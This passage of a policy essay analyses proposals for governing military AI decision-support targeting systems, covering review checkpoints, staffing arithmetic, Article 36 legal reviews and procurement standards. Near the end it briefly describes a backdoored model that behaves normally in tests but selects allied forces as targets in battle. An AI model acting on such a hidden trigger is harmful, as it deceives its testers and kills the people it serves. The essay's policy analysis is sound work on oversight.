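GC REAIM was supposed to provide more substance. Its final report, the *Strategic Guidance Report* (2025), covers military AI as a whole, from the technology and its life cycle to the implications for peace and security. Dorsey's own contribution is easier to see in her policy note on proportionality, which the commission published four months earlier. The commission can only advise, and even if the A Coruña summit had adopted all of its advice, only the states that signed would have been committed to it.

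*The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Paoli, 2025), a policy note from May 2025, describes efforts to govern military AI as "mushrooming". It predates the Geneva exchange and the new UN centre, and Kenya has since announced a fourth REAIM summit for April 2027. The United States, however, has suspended work on its own political declaration on military AI. Just Security warns of "process fatigue", since states of all sizes already struggle to keep up with UN working groups on subjects such as cyber and outer space. A separate forum for decision support would add to that load.

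"Neglect" is a fair word for the UN's treatment of decision support up to 2024, but it is too strong for the period since, because governments and campaigners now discuss the subject regularly. No body has yet been instructed to write rules on it, and the 2025 submission is still correct about that.

A General Assembly working group with decision support named in its mandate would come closest to what Dorsey wants. It could adopt a text by majority vote without waiting for the CCW. Its main weakness is that the United States would probably stay out, and much of Dorsey's evidence comes from American and Israeli operations. Other states, such as Britain, could still accept limits on systems like Project ASGARD. British forces tried out this prototype at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, where its promoters presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

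## The rules she proposes for decision support

Most of Dorsey's proposals don't need a treaty. They would change how armed forces run the targeting cycle, buy software and conduct legal reviews of new weapons. According to the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems*, Dorsey and her co-authors called in their 2025 UN submission for reasserting human legal and cognitive reasoning in military decisions, and for recognising the subtle ways in which software influences judgement. A government could agree to both of these general aims without changing anything, so the more detailed proposals in Dorsey's other work matter more.

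### Time to check a target

Dorsey wants armed forces to build checkpoints into the targeting cycle, where a person must make a legal decision before the target can move to the next stage. The pause would be longer when more is at stake. For the barn, one checkpoint might come when the software puts it on the list and another shortly before the pilot takes off. Each time, an officer would look at the evidence for listing it and ask who is inside.

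In her policy note, Dorsey also recommends training throughout a system's life to counter bias and loss of skill. Commanders would practise judging proportionality by comparing past strikes, including the harm planners expected and the harm that followed, instead of learning numerical thresholds.

Dorsey also proposes comparing predicted civilian harm with the harm found after strikes. If software predicted 20 civilian deaths from 50 strikes and investigators later found 60, planners would have good reason to distrust the next estimate until they knew what had gone wrong. The comparison works only if the force counts the same kinds of harm before and after, and if somebody looks for the dead. A force that records only what its aircraft can see from above may miss deaths and wrongly conclude that its estimates were accurate. Dorsey therefore wants assessments to draw on information from affected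 communities and non-governmental organisations.

The checkpoints require the most labor. If software proposes 1,000 targets an hour, the rate that appears in some of Dorsey's work, and each needs ten minutes of review, every hour creates 10,000 minutes of work. Each reviewer can do 60 minutes of that, so about 167 must work at once. Covering the whole day in eight-hour shifts takes about 500 people, without allowing for breaks or days off.

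The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. In a post discussed below, Dorsey and Sarah Shoker put the American rate in Iran at roughly 1,000 targets a day. At that rate, seven reviewers at a time would be enough, or 21 people over three shifts, which an armed force that can buy the missiles for 1,000 strikes can afford.

Now suppose the force makes the ten-minute review mandatory. Assume also that one proposal in ten is wrong, that reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, and that they never reject a lawful target. The hourly results depend on how many reviewers the force has:

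| | No review | 50 reviewers | 167 reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Targets reviewed | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Lawful targets approved | 900 | 270 | 900 |
| Wrong targets approved | 100 | 15 | 50 |

With 50 reviewers, the rule cuts wrong approvals from 100 to 15, but the reviewers catch only 15 mistakes. The other 70 are among the 700 targets still waiting for review, so they are blocked only while the backlog lasts. If the force hires another 117 reviewers, it again approves all its lawful targets, but it also approves 50 wrong ones an hour.

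The military drawback is that strikes on the 630 lawful targets have to wait. Even ten minutes may be too long for a rocket launcher that is about to fire, but a bunker will still be there tomorrow. Dorsey's idea of matching the delay to the situation makes sense here, because the longest checks would apply to fixed targets, like the one next to the Minab school, and delaying those strikes does the least military harm.

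Reviewers also need something specific to do during a pause. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, doubts that a reviewer could retrace how complex software reached its answer, especially in wartime. He thinks a reviewer could more realistically judge whether the result looks right, or check something the software has not already used. Checking that a person flagged by Lavender was male was a check of the second kind, though a very weak one. In the barn example, an officer could ask for a photograph taken that morning.

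### Building and buying the software

The system's designers decide in advance whether an officer who sees the barn on a screen can open the photograph and see its date. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) want legal duties to shape those decisions. They divide a system's life into four stages: plan, design, develop and deploy.

At the planning stage, the buyer identifies the legal duties that the system will affect. Designers then make it explainable and auditable, so that a reviewer can question a recommendation and an investigator can reconstruct it. During development, engineers test whether it works and meets the legal requirements. After deployment, operators are trained in both the law and the software, and testing continues through updates. Assaad and Dorsey also want governments to demand proof of compliance before they buy, and to reject systems that cannot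 support lawful use.

Much of this is ordinary engineering for equipment that can kill people when it fails. Assaad and Dorsey complain that armed forces have let technology companies skip it, releasing systems first and repairing them later. They admit that their proposal has a limit, because no set of test data can capture everything about a battlefield. So although failing a test is good evidence against a system, passing is much weaker evidence that it will be safe in the next city where it is used.

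In *Testing the Limits* (August 2026), Shoker and Dorsey apply this argument to the companies that make large language models. They start from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense that began in February. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

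Shoker and Dorsey think such "red lines" set a remarkably low bar, because they focus on extreme cases and draw attention away from the targeting software that the companies are helping to build. Neither side's position would have prevented Claude from being used for target lists, because a weapon isn't fully autonomous if an officer approves each name, however quickly.

This is a fair criticism of what red lines cover, but they are still useful. A ban on fully autonomous weapons keeps a person in the process, which is necessary if that person is to be given more time. A company can also write "no fully autonomous weapons" into a contract more easily than it can find out how carefully officers work inside a classified system. Shoker and Dorsey propose putting the burden of proof on states, which would have to show before deployment that their use of a system complies with the law. Companies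 would supply the information states need for this.

Companies mostly evaluate their models in static conditions, to compare them with competitors or show what they can do. Shoker and Dorsey instead want evaluators to test the model together with its data, its interface, the people using it, the chain of command and the speed of the operation. They want to know whether people rely too much on the output, get anchored by it or lose their skills.

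One such test might give targeting staff 1,000 entries containing 50 deliberate mistakes, such as an old record of a building that is now a school. Evaluators would count how many mistakes the staff caught with 20 seconds per entry and how many with ten minutes. The results would replace the guess in the table above that reviewers catch half of the mistakes. Shoker and Dorsey don't say how well a system would have to do to pass, so a government could run the test, publish a mediocre result and deploy the software anyway.

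### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a legal review before deployment. States that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

An Article 36 legal review can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but badly at high speed in a storm. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions for using it.

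It is less clear whether Article 36 covers decision support. In 2024, Bo and Dorsey saw a poor fit between the software and the rules on weapons, but they said its effects can be comparable to those of weapons and called for legal reviews. A year later, Assaad and Dorsey treated it as reviewable, which makes Dorsey's earlier position firmer but doesn't reverse it.

Buchan makes the better argument for including it. Under the definition he uses, a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a "direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. A ship's navigation software does not meet this definition, but he thinks Lavender and the Gospel do because they help staff find people and buildings to attack, even though a person makes the final decision. His argument is persuasive because an army that can find a hundred times as many targets is better at attacking. But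 the treaty's drafters did not define the terms, so a government could adopt a narrower reading.

Project Maven, the American programme behind the Maven Smart System, shows why a single review may not be enough. According to Assaad and Dorsey, it began as a tool for analysing video, but operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting. They call this "intention creep". A lawyer who has approved software for spotting trucks in drone footage hasn't considered whether it should also help to choose targets.

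Assaad and Dorsey suggest that continuous or repeated reviews may be necessary, because machine-learning models can change after deployment. Buchan disagrees about continuous review and thinks a new review is due only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't count, but altering defensive cyber software so that it attacks the enemy's networks would.

Both approaches would cover Maven's move into targeting. They differ on a routine update that doesn't change the software's purpose but makes it flag more civilians. Nobody can tell whether such an update is material without testing it, so Buchan's rule still depends on the regular testing that Assaad and Dorsey want.

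More seriously, Article 36 may not apply to Maven at all. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I. It reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but not means of warfare more generally. Buchan cites US Army rules from 1979 that count a component as part of a weapon system only if it directly causes injury or damage. Software that passes a list to a commander would probably not qualify.

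Assaad and Dorsey reply that the duty to review arguably binds every state as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The evidence for this is thin. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but observers know of fewer than 20 that carry out reviews. The United States and Israel are both outside the protocol. The United States expressly denies that Article 36 is customary, and Israel praises reviews without calling them obligatory. Buchan finds a firmer basis in the Geneva Conventions' duty to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law, which he thinks requires a review before a force fields new equipment. This duty is narrower because it doesn't cover early research or other branches of international law.

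Even a state that conducts reviews might approve the systems that worry Dorsey most. She and Assaad concede that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass, because the problem was less their design than how staff used them. Reviewers assess a system's expected use, and developers don't list spending only 20 seconds on each target as an expected use. A demanding reviewer could still make approval conditional on no analyst handling more than six targets an hour. But states usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders would not know whether that condition existed or whether anyone followed it.

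### Whether existing law is enough

Wolf's article suggests that the rule on precautions already requires much of what Dorsey asks for. He argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies every time a force makes a choice that could put a civilian on a target list. Those choices include whether to use the software, which features it looks for and the score at which it flags somebody.

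The score at which the software flags someone may matter more than anything the reviewer does later. In one of Wolf's examples, software flags only people who show every suspicious feature, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known militant. It is wrong about one person in 100, but it misses half of the real fighters. If the force lowers the requirement to 90% of the features, it finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. A commander can protect civilians by raising the required score, without adding reviewers. Dorsey says less about this kind of precaution because her proposals for the targeting process concentrate on the reviewer.

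The word "feasible" is hard to interpret. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages. A measure that halves the number of wrong flags would remove 100 mistakes from a list of 1,000 people if the software is wrong about two in ten, but only five if it is wrong about one in 100. The law might require the measure in the first case but not the second. A force therefore has to find out the software's error rate before it can know what the law requires, and Wolf regards measuring that rate as a precaution in itself.

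Wolf expects commanders to quantify the balance between harm and military disadvantage, which is the habit Dorsey fears. The conflict is partly avoidable, because she mainly objects to using a figure to settle questions of judgement, such as whether four deaths are excessive. A force can measure, at least roughly, how often software mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

Shoker and Dorsey also argue that technology can raise the legal standard a force must meet by making extra precautions feasible. According to a Pentagon report they discuss, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% during an Army exercise. They object that nobody has independently verified the figure and that faster checks are not necessarily better. If the tool does work, however, lack of time becomes a much weaker excuse for not checking.

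Existing law therefore contains most of the standard Dorsey needs. It does not specify how many minutes are enough, and the armed force that wants to move quickly also decides what is feasible. Wolf himself says that precautions are no "silver bullet".

### Who would enforce a pause

Designers could impose a pause most directly through the software, by keeping the "approve" button inactive until the officer has opened the latest image and seen its date. But a commander who can order a pause can usually order its removal, and will be tempted to do so when the enemy is moving faster. Assaad and Dorsey appeal to self-interest, arguing that an armed force loses legitimacy when it causes unlawful harm. But that loss often comes long after the battle, while the advantage of speed is immediate.

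Military lawyers and civilian-protection staff could resist the pressure, but Defense Secretary Hegseth has cut the protection staff. Shoker and Dorsey report that, during the war on Iran, he also ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, to decision support. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets. They would also make a specific person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon would keep readable records of the system's reasoning and conduct mandatory legal reviews of decision support as a "means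 or method of warfare".

They also recommend more research on security and reliability, stricter purchasing standards, and training for operators, commanders and technical staff. Much of this matches Dorsey's list, but the memo says more about sabotage, such as an enemy tampering with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but selects allied forces as targets in battle. It also presents unreliable software as a danger to American troops, which may persuade the Pentagon more than an appeal to international law.

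The changes to the directive have two advantages over Dorsey's international proposals. The Pentagon could adopt them without any other country's consent, and they would close the gap left by the American policy on weapons reviews. But reviewing every target at every stage would take many people. At 1,000 targets an hour, three ten-minute reviews per target would occupy 500 people at once. Naming an accountable person could help, because that person would have a strong reason to insist on enough time for the reviews. If the force refused to allow that time, though, the rule would mainly identify whom to blame. A defence secretary could also cancel the changes.

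A binding international rule would be harder to cancel, but Dorsey has said little about what it should contain. She and Bo did not say what the framework they proposed in 2024 would contain. In a Dutch newspaper a year later, they called for international regulation through the General Assembly, with "human judgment and control" as the standard and more transparency from developers and users, according to the Asser Institute's *Scholars warn for silent revolution in warfare driven by AI-powered decision systems* (2025). The UN submission and her policy note call for wider discussion. These proposals are much less definite than Human Rights Watch's moratorium and do not settle whether the result should be a treaty, which systems it would cover, what it would forbid or who would check compliance.

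She has some reason to avoid a fixed minimum review time, such as ten minutes. It could become an anchor, like the American casualty cut-offs, and reviewers might treat ten minutes as enough for a crowded apartment block because it met the rule. A rule could instead require a force to show that its reviewers catch a given share of planted mistakes at the speed at which it intends to fight, and to slow down if they don't.
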